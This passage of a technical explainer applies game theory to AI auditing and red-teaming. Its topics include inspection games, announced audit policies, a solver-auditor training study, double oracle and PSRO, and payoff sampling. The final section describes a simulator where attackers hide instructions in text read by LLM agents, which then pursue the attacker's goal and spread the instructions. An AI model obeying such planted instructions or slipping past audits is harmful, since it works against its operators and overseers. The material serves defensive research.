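Where correlation does help, the players need a mediator they both trust to draw from the agreed distribution and keep each recommendation private. If a lab that was told to wait learned that its rival was also waiting, it would release. Learning algorithms can sometimes replace the mediator. If both players adjust over many rounds until neither could have gained by consistently replacing one of its strategies with another, the frequencies with which they have played each pair of strategies approach the set of correlated equilibria. The history of play then coordinates the players, so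 both have to keep learning from the same repeated game, and they can't choose which correlated equilibrium they end up near.

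## How are developer-auditor games solved, and what changes if the audit policy is announced first?

Published models of auditing are mostly easier to solve than general games, because they have few strategies or a convenient structure. The simplest have a formula for the equilibrium. In others, the auditor announces its policy before the developer acts, which makes the game easier to solve and usually leaves the auditor better off.

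### The inspection game

The smallest model of an audit is the inspection game, a two-by-two game in which the developer chooses whether to comply and the auditor chooses whether to audit.

| | no audit | audit |
|---|---|---|
| comply | 0, 0 | 0, −c |
| violate | g, −h | −ℓ, −c |

The developer gains g from an undetected violation and loses ℓ if caught. An audit costs the auditor c, and an undetected violation does harm h, which an audit prevents. All four numbers are positive, and h is larger than c, because otherwise the auditor would never gain by auditing.

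No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so each side must make the other indifferent. If the auditor audits with probability q, a violation earns the developer g(1 − q) − ℓq on average, and compliance earns 0. These are equal at

q = g/(g + ℓ).

If the developer violates with probability p, staying away costs the auditor hp and auditing costs it c. These are equal at

p = c/h.

The audit example consists of two of these games, one for each area. In area 1, g = 2, ℓ = 6 and h = 2, so the formulas give an audit rate of 1/4 and a violation rate of 1/2. In area 2, g = 1, ℓ = 1 and h = 4, so the audit rate is 1/2 and the violation rate is 1/4. These match the equilibrium probabilities we found earlier by solving the full three-by-three game. Solving each area separately works here because the audit rates add up to 3/4, as do the violation rates, leaving a probability of 1/4 each for "no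 audit" and "comply". With more areas, the sums could exceed 1, and the formulas would then fail.

### Heavier penalties, fewer audits

The penalty ℓ appears only in the formula for the audit rate, so a heavier penalty makes audits rarer but does not change the violation rate. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion in his 1990 article *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*.

This contradicts the usual economic view of deterrence, from Gary Becker's 1968 model of the rational offender. If the chance of being caught is fixed, a heavier penalty makes crime less attractive. In the inspection game, the chance isn't fixed. When the loss for a detected skip in area 1 rises from 6 to 14, the audit rate there halves and the developer still skips half the time. The share of cases with an undetected skip therefore rises from 37.5% to about 44%. The auditor is no better off, because the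 extra harm offsets its savings on audits.

Violations fall in this model only if the auditor's incentives change. Halving the audit cost c halves the violation rate c/h. Letting the auditor keep a fine f from each violation it catches lowers the rate to c/(h + f), so the paradox depends on the auditor gaining nothing from the penalty.

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut had some participants decide whether to steal money and others decide whether to pay for inspections. Heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but also to less theft. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen tested fines and bonuses in a game where an employer could pay to inspect a worker. Fines went to the employer, so the theory predicts that they reduce shirking, and they did. The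 theory also predicts that bonuses for workers found working during an inspection increase shirking, because they make inspections more expensive for the employer, but the experiment found no such increase.

People seem to respond to their own payoffs more than the equilibrium predicts. In 2001, Goeree and Holt reported results from a different two-by-two game that also has only a mixed equilibrium. When they quadrupled one player's payoff for one outcome, the share of players in that role who chose the action that could earn it rose from about half to 96%, though in equilibrium it should have stayed at half. So an auditor shouldn't assume that heavier penalties will have no effect on violations. The prediction that inspectors inspect less when penalties rise has held up better.

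### A solver and an auditor in training

Agarwal and colleagues, at Princeton, apply the inspection game to their solver and auditor, two language models that are trained together. The solver receives r_A if a check finds its answer aligned or if there is no check, and the lower amount r_M if the check finds it misaligned. A misaligned answer also gives the solver Ω, the temptation to misbehave, which represents the pull of ordinary training towards behaviour such as confident guessing. The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for challenging a good one, and pays r_audit for every audit. The equilibrium is

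p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp), p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

In the notation above, Ω is g and r_A − r_M is g + ℓ, so the second formula gives the same audit rate as before. The paper also covers imperfect checks. If a check exposes 80% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones, the equilibrium audit rate is Ω/(r_A − r_M) divided by 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1), or about 43% higher than with perfect checks.

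A designer could choose rewards that put this equilibrium at any combination of alignment and auditing probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues don't aim for it, because training doesn't generally settle at the equilibrium and the models may be unable to reach the required probabilities whatever their weights. The designer's preferred outcome, a solver that is always aligned and an auditor that never needs to check, isn't an equilibrium when Ω is positive. But the models learn gradually, so changing the rewards during training might keep them close to that outcome.

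A controller therefore picks from eight sets of rewards. It trains both models with one set, tests them on fresh tasks and scores the results. The scores are fixed and reflect the designer's values: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor lets through, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. The controller then chooses the next set by Thompson sampling, which favours options that have done well but keeps trying uncertain ones. Older scores count for less because the models have changed since.

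### What the 52% and 32% measure

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming, in both roles. The solver either wrote Python code for a problem or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the code, and either abstained or wrote one test that it expected the code to fail. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates of the solver followed by 75 of the auditor.

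Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive rewards with three baselines. The first kept a simple correctness reward throughout. The second kept the default set of rewards from which the controller's eight were built. The third trained only the solver, with 150 updates per round.

The paper's "hallucination rate" is the share of all tasks on which the solver submits code that fails the tests. On 200 validation tasks, with eight attempts at each, adaptive rewards lowered it from 61.9% to 28.6%. The three baselines ended at 60.8%, 59.8% and 62.2%, and the 52% reduction is relative to the lowest of these. The 32% reduction comes from 400 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, where the rate was 56.75% with adaptive rewards and 84% with the fixed reward for correctness.

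A solver can lower this rate by writing better code or by declining more tasks. On LiveCodeBench, nearly all of the improvement seems to come from declining. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the trained solver failed 85% of the tasks, compared with 85.25% for the original model. The trained solver did choose well which tasks to decline, since it failed 99% of them when forced to answer. But it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness, and it scored below the untrained model under the designer's table of values.

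Each method also had only one training run. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, so repeating the training might give a different gap.

The baseline with default rewards comes closest to showing the dynamics of an inspection game. Its auditor almost stopped auditing, and abstained 99.7% of the time in a check partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues say that the solver's improvement removed the incentive to audit. That may be part of the reason, but almost 60% of the solver's validation answers were still wrong at the end, so the auditor still had many errors to find. The default rewards may simply have made it unprofitable for a small model to attempt a test.

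The study measured how often the solver was wrong and how often the auditor noticed. It doesn't test the equilibrium formula, because the designers chose the rewards and nobody measured Ω.

### Announcing the audit policy

A real auditor usually can't rewrite both sides' payoffs, but it may be able to move first. Suppose the auditor in the audit example publicly commits to staying away with probability 1/4, auditing area 1 with probability 1/4 and auditing area 2 with probability 1/2. These are the same probabilities as in the simultaneous equilibrium, so all three of the developer's options still earn 0, and always complying is a best response. If the developer complies, the auditor's payoff rises from −2 to −0.75, which is the cost of auditing three times out of four.

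Full compliance was impossible in the simultaneous game because the auditor would have responded by not auditing. Once the auditor has announced its policy, it can no longer respond this way, and it does better as a result. The developer earns 0 in both games.

When one player (the leader) announces a mixed strategy and the other (the follower) best-responds, the solution is called a commitment equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute one with linear programs. The follower need not randomise, because some pure strategy is always a best response to the announced strategy. So for each of the follower's pure strategies, we can find the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make it a best response, then choose the one that is best for the leader overall.

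For the developer's strategy i, the program is

maximise Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ subject to
Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ aₕⱼyⱼ for every other row h,
with the yⱼ nonnegative and adding up to 1.

For "comply", the auditor maximises −(y₂ + y₃), and the two constraints are that neither skip earns more than 0:

2y₁ − 6y₂ + 2y₃ ≤ 0,
y₁ + y₂ − y₃ ≤ 0.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the first constraint means that y₂ is at least 1/4, and the second means that y₃ is at least 1/2. The cheapest policy sets y₂ = 1/4 and y₃ = 1/2. The other two programs work the same way.

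| Developer's response | Best policy that induces it (no audit, audit 1, audit 2) | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| comply | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | −0.75 |
| skip 1 | (7/8, 1/8, 0) | −1.875 |
| skip 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | −2.75 |

The auditor picks the first row. In the second row, the auditor openly tolerates skipped tests in area 1 and audits that area one time in eight, which is as often as it can without making the developer switch to area 2. The auditor would still do slightly better with this policy than the −2 it gets without an announcement.

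Some of the programs may have no solution. If a developer caught in area 2 lost only 0.25, deterring it there would take an audit rate of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Adding the 1/4 needed in area 1 brings the total above 1, so no policy would make the developer comply, and the auditor would have to choose between the other two rows.

### Why commitment is easier to compute

When the auditor commits to a policy first, solving a game with 1,000 developer strategies takes 1,000 linear programs, each solvable in polynomial time. The computation is therefore polynomial in the size of the payoff tables, while finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete. Nash equilibrium is hard because each side's probabilities have to make the other side's probabilities optimal, whereas commitment leaves only the auditor's probabilities to find.

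Announcing the audit policy first also removes the need to choose between equilibria. Several policies may be optimal for the auditor, but they all give it the same payoff. If the developer breaks ties between best responses in the auditor's favor, this payoff is at least as high as the auditor's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. This is because the auditor could announce its strategy from that equilibrium, and the developer's equilibrium strategy would still be a best response. In a zero-sum game, the auditor's payoff is the same whether or not it announces its policy first, by the minimax theorem.

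Higher penalties also help the auditor if it commits to a policy first. If the developer's loss for a detected skip in area 1 rises from 6 to 14, the auditor can halve its audits there and still deter the developer. The auditor's payoff then improves from −0.75 to −0.625, whereas without an announcement it stays at −2.

The method works only when there is one follower and the leader's strategies are few enough to list in a table. Even with two followers, the problem is hard in general. When there are too many audit plans to list, solving the game requires the methods in the next section.

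### When the developer is indifferent

The auditor's payoff of −0.75 depends on the assumption that the developer complies, even though the developer earns 0 from every option under the announced policy. If the developer skipped area 2 instead, it would still earn 0, but the auditor would get −2.75.

The simplest remedy is to audit a little more. If the auditor checks area 1 with probability 0.26 and area 2 with probability 0.51, skipping area 1 lowers the developer's expected payoff by 0.08 and skipping area 2 lowers it by 0.02, so compliance is the developer's only best response. The auditor then gets −0.77. A smaller increase in auditing would bring its payoff closer to −0.75, but an auditor that assumes the developer will break ties against it can never reach −0.75 exactly.

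A larger margin also protects against errors in the payoffs. Suppose the constraints require the developer's payoff from complying to exceed its payoff from each skip by at least 0.1. The auditor's best policy then audits area 1 with probability 0.2625 and area 2 with probability 0.55, for a payoff of −0.8125. Now suppose the auditor has underestimated the developer's gain from an undetected skip in area 2, which is really 1.1. Without the margin, skipping area 2 would earn the developer 0.05, so it would skip. With the margin, skipping would lose it 0.055, so it would comply. The margin lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.0625 but in this case avoids a payoff near −2.75.

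Extra audits can't break every tie between the developer's options. Suppose the developer can skip area 2 either by leaving the tests out or by faking the results, that both give it the same payoff under every audit policy, and that faked results do more harm. A cautious auditor then has to assume the results will be faked whenever it calculates the harm from a skip.

The auditor also has to be bound by its announcement. Once the developer complies, every audit wastes money, so an auditor that is free to cut back will want to. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to enforce the commitment during training, though their main experiment doesn't use it. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share ρ of the rest. This share is drawn after the solver and the auditor have acted, so neither can avoid the draw, and an auditor that has stopped flagging can't hide the solver's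 errors. If the judge is accurate, the solver is deterred whenever ρ is above Ω/(r_A − r_M). This threshold equals the equilibrium audit rate, but the review continues even when the solver behaves well.

### Choosing the punishment too

So far the penalties have been fixed. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin, Datta, Procaccia and Sinha, 2013) lets the auditor choose the punishment along with the audit probabilities. The auditor is an organisation, such as a hospital, that checks whether its employees misuse personal records. Harsh punishment deters misuse but also harms the organisation, for example by creating a hostile workplace.

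The condition for deterrence in one area, g − (g + ℓ)q ≤ 0, is linear in q if ℓ is a known number. If the auditor chooses both ℓ and q, the condition contains the product ℓq, so the problem can no longer be solved with linear programs, and the set of policies that satisfy all such conditions may no longer be convex. Blocki and colleagues still go through the possible targets one at a time, but each target needs a more complicated optimisation. Their algorithm gets as close as desired to the best policy in polynomial time.

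Suppose there is only one area to audit. Let g = 2, let an audit cost 1, and let each unit of punishment cost the auditor 0.02. With a punishment of ℓ units, deterring the developer costs the auditor 2/(2 + ℓ) for audits and 0.02ℓ for punishment. The total is lowest at ℓ = 8, where the audit rate is 1/5 and the cost is 0.36. A maximal penalty with hardly any audits, which Becker's theory tends to favour, is optimal only if punishment costs the auditor nothing.

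### A population that picks the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) replaces the single follower with a large population. In its main example, applicants to a welfare agency report their own circumstances, and higher reports bring higher payments. The agency announces an audit probability for each possible report. If these probabilities allow several equilibria, the applicants settle on the one worst for the agency.

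The problem is easy to solve despite the many followers, because the value of a false report doesn't depend on who makes it. A false report of type k earns pay(k) − pₖ·pen(k), where pₖ is the audit probability and pen(k) the penalty. Let u be the highest of these amounts. Everyone entitled to less than u lies, and everyone entitled to more tells the truth. The agency only has to decide where to set this threshold and which false report should be the most tempting. With m types, there are on the order of m² policies to compare, and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in time proportional to m². It can't be much faster, because just reading the table of what each report is worth to the agency takes that long.

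Algorithms can find only a nearly optimal policy here, because a best one may not exist. Suppose half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, a false one earns 2 − 4p, so applicants entitled to 1 lie if p is below 1/4 and tell the truth if it is above. Just above 1/4, the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 1/4, these applicants are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie and the agency's payoff is 0.25. Any policy above 1/4 can be improved by moving a little closer to 1/4, so no policy is best. An agency that audits 26% of high claims gets 1.87, which is 0.005 below the limit.

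Das and colleagues also prove that heavier penalties never hurt the agency. If a penalty doubles, the agency can audit half as often and leave every applicant's incentives unchanged. Unlike in the simultaneous inspection game, the announced policy keeps applicants honest while the agency saves money.

The agency can't do better by waiting to see the reports before it sets the audit rates, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. An agency that doesn't know how many applicants of each type to expect can learn a policy over repeated rounds, with an average shortfall that goes to zero even if the mix keeps changing. These results are theorems about assumed payoffs. The paper uses a real US benefit programme as motivation but doesn't estimate anyone's gains or losses from it.

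### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

In the machine-unlearning game of *Governing AI Forgetting*, the operator of a model picks a number z that measures how much influence the deleted data may keep, and the auditor picks the number of tests m. More thorough deletion (a smaller z) makes the model less accurate, and this loss of accuracy reduces the operator's payoff by K/z, where K grows with the square of the share of data to be deleted. The tests expose the operator with probability 1 − e^(−mz). An exposed operator pays a fine F and has to lower z to a required level z₀.

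If the operator has chosen z, one more test is worth its cost c as long as Fze^(−mz) is above c, so the auditor's best response is m = ln(Fz/c)/z. Substituting this into the condition for the operator's best response leaves one equation with one unknown:

((F + K/z₀)z − K) · ln(Fz/c) = K.

The paper proves that it has exactly one solution, which a computer can find by repeated halving.

The paper's simulations use F = 20, c = 1 and z₀ = 0.1. If users want 2% of the data deleted, K is 0.8, and solving the equation gives z ≈ 0.084 and about 6.2 tests, which expose the operator 40% of the time. (Like the paper's main analysis, this ignores a small correction for false alarms.)

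If the auditor announces the number of tests first, it can predict the operator's response to each number and choose the one that gives the auditor the highest payoff. With the same inputs, it announces only about 2.7 tests. The operator then deletes less thoroughly, at z ≈ 0.119, and the chance of exposure falls to 27%. The auditor's payoff still rises from about 0.91 to 1.32, and the operator is better off too.

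Announcing the policy produced full compliance in the audit example but weakens compliance here because the two auditors have different goals. This one counts fines as income and subtracts z from its payoff with equal weight, but z is around 0.1 while net income is around 2, so thorough deletion has little effect on its payoff. The paper proves that the announced policy always gives the auditor a higher payoff, and that it weakens deletion whenever the weight on income is high enough relative to the weight on deletion. A regulator that cares mostly about deletion would use its announcement to commit to more tests. Anyone who proposes publishing an audit policy should therefore say what the auditor is trying to maximise.

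The paper also reports that, paradoxically, when fines are high the auditor may run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. The operator deletes less thoroughly as requests grow, so each test is more likely to expose it. With the numbers above, the effect is slight. The number of tests peaks at about 7.4, when users want around 5% of the data deleted, and falls to about 7.1 when they want 25% deleted. The paper offers its model as only one plausible explanation for why China has reduced required audits while deletion requests are expected to grow.

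Only the cost of deletion is based on measurements. The authors trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 1,000 images, deleted some of the data and chose a constant in K that keeps the theoretical loss above the measured one. They assumed the fine, the cost of a test and the auditor's weights. The paper's headline figure, that announced audits raise the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549%, is relative to a rule that ignores how the operator reacts. It therefore greatly overstates what an auditor gains from an announcement if its policy already accounts for the operator's reaction.

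### A regulator that moves first

When players move in turn and see all earlier moves, we can solve the game by backward induction. We find the last player's best response to every situation, then the previous player's best choice given that response, and so on back to the first move. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use this method in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to study safety standards for a general-purpose model that another company adapts.

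The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The generalist then builds a model with safety level s₀, at a cost of s₀². The specialist raises the level to s₁, at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)². The product earns revenue s₁, and we can suppose that the companies split it equally. (The paper allows other costs and other splits.)

The specialist earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so without regulation it adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The generalist anticipates this and also invests up to a level of 0.25. The product ends up at a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

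Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by bringing the product up to 0.49 alone. The generalist's payoff rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by a quarter at the lower end. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that leaves both companies a share of the revenue, some minimum makes the product less safe.

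A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. If it requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies couldn't sustain this agreement without the rule, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would do better to stop at 0.75. The rule commits both companies, much as the announcement commits the auditor in the audit example.

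Laufer and colleagues chose the costs and revenues for illustration rather than measuring them at any company. They also assume that the companies obey the rule, so the model has no auditor. But the specialist could gain 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75, and the generalist could gain about 0.16 by investing only enough to keep the specialist in business. Without perfect enforcement, the regulator and the companies are therefore in an inspection game again. If getting caught left the specialist 0.1875 worse off than complying, the regulator would have to announce an audit rate of at least 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.1875), or one in four, to deter it.

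## How is a game solved when the strategies are too many to list?

Every method so far has started from complete payoff tables, but these are often too large to write down. An auditor who can inspect 10 of 100 systems has about 17 trillion inspection plans to choose from. A red team that writes prompts of 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts.

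A good strategy may still be simple. If the 100 systems are identical, the auditor can divide them into ten groups of ten and inspect one group at random. Every system then has a 10% chance of inspection, and no mixture of the 17 trillion plans can give every system a higher chance. More generally, if one side of a zero-sum game has 100 pure strategies, the other side has an optimal mixture of at most 100 of its own, however many it has, but finding those strategies is hard.

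### Growing the lists

In 2003 Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle algorithm, which starts with short lists of strategies and adds to them only when necessary. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response to a given mixed strategy. The algorithm needs one for each player:

1. Start with one or more pure strategies per player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game that allows only the listed strategies.
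3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture among *all* of the player's strategies, listed or not.
4. If neither player can gain by switching to its best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2.

Step 3 is often easy, even when the strategies are too many to list, because the opponent's mixture is fixed. Suppose the auditor knows how likely the developer is to break the rules in each of the 100 systems, and how much harm an undetected violation there would do. The best plan is to inspect the ten systems where probability times harm is highest, so the oracle only has to sort 100 numbers.

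Suppose the attacker in the filter example can also use a third technique, T3, which succeeds with probability 0.4 against D1 and 0.45 against D2. If the lists start with D1 and T1, the algorithm takes four rounds:

| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Success rate against the best filter | Success rate of the best attack | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | T1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | T2 |
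| 2 | D1 | T2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | D2 |
| 3 | D1 3/8, D2 5/8 | T1 1/2, T2 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.431 | T3 |
| 4 | D1 5/9, D2 4/9 | T2 1/9, T3 8/9 | 0.422 | 0.422 | nothing |

The small game in round 3 is the original filter example. Against the defender's mixture in that game, T3 succeeds with probability 3/8 × 0.4 + 5/8 × 0.45 = 0.431, which is above 0.35, so it joins the list. The defender then runs D1 more often, until T2 and T3 succeed equally often. T1 would now succeed only 28% of the time, so the attacker stops using it.

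In every round, the value of the full game lies between the two success rates in the table, so an analyst who stopped after round 3 would know that it is between 0.35 and 0.431.

### Why the algorithm stops, and how long it can take

Suppose the small game has value v. Every listed attack succeeds with probability at most v against the defender's mixture, so any attack that does better is not on the list. Similarly, any filter that lets fewer attacks through against the attacker's mixture is not on the defender's list. Each round therefore either ends the process or adds at least one new strategy. If the full game has m strategies for one player and n for the other, and each list starts with one, the algorithm stops within m + n − 1 rounds. In the filter example, the algorithm takes four rounds, which is the maximum for a game of that size. When it stops, each player's mixture is a best response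 to the other's among all of that player's strategies, so the pair is an equilibrium of the full game.

This limit is useless with 10²⁵⁰ prompts, and some games reach it or come close. If a game's only equilibrium uses every strategy, the algorithm has to add them all. The algorithm can also be slow when the equilibrium is simple. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to n, and the player with the higher number wins 1 divided by the difference. In the only equilibrium, both players pick n. But the best response to any smaller number is the next number up, so if both lists start with 1, the algorithm adds 2, then 3, and so on up to n.

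### What changes in general-sum games

The argument for stopping also holds when the game isn't zero-sum, so the final pair is still an equilibrium of the full game. But each small game is then general-sum, and may be hard to solve once the lists get long.

The intermediate results are also less informative, because there is no single value to narrow down. On the audit example, starting from "comply" and "no audit", the algorithm ends up including all six strategies. The auditor's equilibrium payoff in the successive small games is 0, −2, −1, −3 and finally −2, so an analyst who stopped early could have overestimated or underestimated it.

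The starting lists can also determine which equilibrium the algorithm finds. Suppose two labs each earn 1 if they both use reporting format A, 2 if they both use format B, and nothing if their formats differ. If both lists start with only A, neither lab can gain by switching alone, so the algorithm stops without adding B to either list.

### Training the best responses

Sorting solves the auditor's problem, but finding the best way to attack a computer network over hundreds of moves requires a more complex method. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle for such games. Each strategy is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, and is usually a neural network. PSRO finds a best response by training a new policy with reinforcement learning, in which the policy plays against the opponent's current mixture many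 times and actions that earn more become more likely.

Training rarely finds an exact best response, which makes the stopping test less reliable. Suppose the red team in the filter example fails to find T3 when it trains a new attack in round 3. The process stops, and the defender concludes that at most 35% of attacks will succeed, although T3 succeeds 43% of the time. Errors in training the attacker always make the defence look better than it is. If training were guaranteed to come within δ of the best response, both players' regrets at the end would be at most δ, but reinforcement learning generally gives no such guarantee. The limit on the number of rounds also has no practical effect, because there are so many possible networks that training can keep producing slightly different ones. Analysts therefore usually stop after a set number of rounds.

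Researchers can sometimes bound the error that comes from restricting a policy's actions. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) speeds up training on large networks by letting the policy act only on the few devices that look most relevant. The number of these devices grows with the logarithm of the network's size and can be as low as five on a network of 20,000. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if this restriction loses at most ε at any one step, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the game discounts each later step. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε. The proof assumes that the values of all actions are known exactly, which they aren't in training.

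Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Code-Space Response Oracles* that training can also take millions or billions of simulated games, and that the resulting networks are hard to interpret. They instead ask a language model to write each best response as a computer program. They tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs in a game of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Their most robust variant lost by about 25 points on average to the program that did best against it, compared with 423 for PSRO with reinforcement learning.

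Hennes and colleagues call this loss "within population exploitability". It is a lower bound on exploitability as defined here, because an opponent outside the 43 may cause a larger loss. A player that chose at random in every round would have a true exploitability of zero.

### Measuring payoffs

PSRO also has to fill in the payoff table for the listed policies, which it can only do by running each pair against each other. Because the results vary by chance, estimating an attack's success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence can take almost 400 attempts. If each side has 50 policies, the table has 2,500 cells, and filling it can take about a million attempts.

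*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that many estimated payoffs can be badly wrong without affecting the result. It starts from a known bound by Karl Tuyls and colleagues. If τ is the largest error in any estimated payoff, an equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most 2τ in the true game, because a player's alternatives may be up to τ better than estimated and its current mixture up to τ worse.

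This bound depends on the worst cell in the table, even if neither player ever uses it. But a player's regret depends only on what it earns against the opponent's actual mixture, so Lanier and colleagues weight each error by the probability that the opponent uses the strategy concerned. Let Δ be the table of the defender's estimated payoffs minus the true ones, and let p and q be the defender's and attacker's mixtures in an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. Then

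defender's regret ≤ maxᵢ (−Δq)ᵢ + pᵀΔq.

The first term is the largest amount by which the estimates understate the defender's payoff from any alternative. The second is the amount by which they overstate the defender's current payoff. Errors in the opposite directions do not raise the bound. The attacker's bound has the same form.

For example, take the final round of the filter example and suppose we had estimated T1's success rate against D1 as 0.3 instead of 0.1, with every other cell exact. T1 would still look worse than T2 and T3, so the equilibrium would be unchanged and its true exploitability would be zero. The paper gives four bounds, each tighter than the last:

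| Bound on exploitability | Result here |
|---|---|
| twice the largest error | 0.4 |
| twice the largest weighted error | 0.222 |
| largest weighted error of any strategy, plus the weighted error of the current mixture | 0.111 |
| the same, but counting only errors in harmful directions | 0 |

The defender runs D1 with probability 5/9, so the weighted error is 5/9 × 0.2 = 0.111. The attacker never uses T1, so the T1 column doesn't affect the defender's regret, and only the attacker's side contributes to the error.

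Underestimating an attack that nobody currently uses is much worse than overestimating it. If T1 really succeeded half the time against both filters but we had recorded 0.1 against D1, we would compute the same equilibrium and believe that the success rate was 0.422. An attacker who switched to T1 would get 0.5.

### Choosing which cells to measure

To check an equilibrium, we need each player's payoffs against the strategies the opponent actually uses. If the pools contain n_D and n_A strategies, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of cells that matter is

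n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

With 21 strategies per side and two in each support, that is 80 of the 441 cells. With twelve in each support, it is 360, so the savings are small. Games of strong conflict tend to have larger supports and therefore save less.

The supports aren't known in advance, so Lanier and colleagues estimate them as they go. Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), adds four steps to each round of PSRO:

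1. Train several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far, including those from earlier rounds, and use them to predict the rest. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
2. Solve many plausible versions of the game, each with some strategies left out and the unmeasured payoffs drawn at random around their predictions. Average the resulting mixtures, then blend in a little of the uniform mixture so that no strategy has zero weight.
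3. Score each unmeasured cell by multiplying the average probabilities of its row and column by the uncertainty of its prediction.
4. Usually simulate the cell with the highest score, but 15% of the time choose a cell at random.

The random choices reduce the risk of missing a strategy that looks like another but behaves differently. The networks are given only a short description of each policy, such as how it acts in 32 test situations. Two policies can act the same way in all of these situations but differently in others, and so have very different payoffs. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that uses only such descriptions and past measurements will miss a decisive attack in some games.

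They first tested RWPS on invented games with 21 strategies per side, whose true payoffs they knew. In one, each strategy had a hidden quality that determined its payoffs. The other was a small Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. After twelve rounds of PSRO, averaged over 16 runs, the exploitability was:

| How the table is filled in | Simulations | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
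|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| random cells, with a flat guess for the rest | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| every cell | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search is an older method that looks for a stable pair of pure strategies and measures the alternatives to it. RWPS clearly beat it on both games. On the hidden-quality game, RWPS did about as well as measuring every cell, using a third of the simulations. On Blotto, where equilibria used about twelve strategies per side, measuring every cell worked better than RWPS.

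The hidden-quality game favoured RWPS because the descriptions given to the networks were calculated from the hidden quality. In a separate comparison with five runs, random descriptions raised the exploitability of RWPS from 0.045 to 0.060, while minimum-regret-first search reached 0.053 without using descriptions. The benefit of RWPS on a real problem will therefore depend partly on how well an analyst can describe the policies.

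### Attacks on computer networks and LLM agents

Lanier and colleagues also tried RWPS on simulated cyberattacks in *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025). In this simulator, an attacker tries to compromise the devices on a network while a defender tries to keep them working. The simulator draws on a public database of real vulnerabilities, and the attacker may know of some that the defender doesn't. The game is general-sum because defensive measures such as resetting a device also interrupt useful work.

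The second simulator, the Agentic Network Security Game, replaces the devices with agents run by large language models. The attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent that follows them pursues the attacker's goal, often while still finishing its normal task, and can pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut it off from the network. Audits are unreliable, and the attacker can't see which agents the defender has reset.

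On both simulators, the program solved the small games by support enumeration, with Lemke–Howson as a backup. The tests began with most of the payoff table already filled in:

| | CyGym | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies per side | 6 | 7 |
| Cells measured in advance | 25 of 36 | 36 of 49 |
| Cells left to buy | 11 | 13 |
| Purchases RWPS needed to reach its lowest exploitability | 1 | 1 |

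On CyGym, random sampling with a flat guess and minimum-regret-first search each needed most of the 11 remaining cells to reach the same level. But a version of RWPS that picked cells at random did about as well as the full method, so the gain there came mostly from the predictions. The choice of cells mattered more on the network of LLM agents. With random choices, exploitability was about 21,100 payoff units after one cell and 15,700 after three, and it took four cells to reach the level that the full method reached with one. The neural networks predicted worse than a flat guess in this game, so every version of RWPS used a simpler model based on row and column averages.

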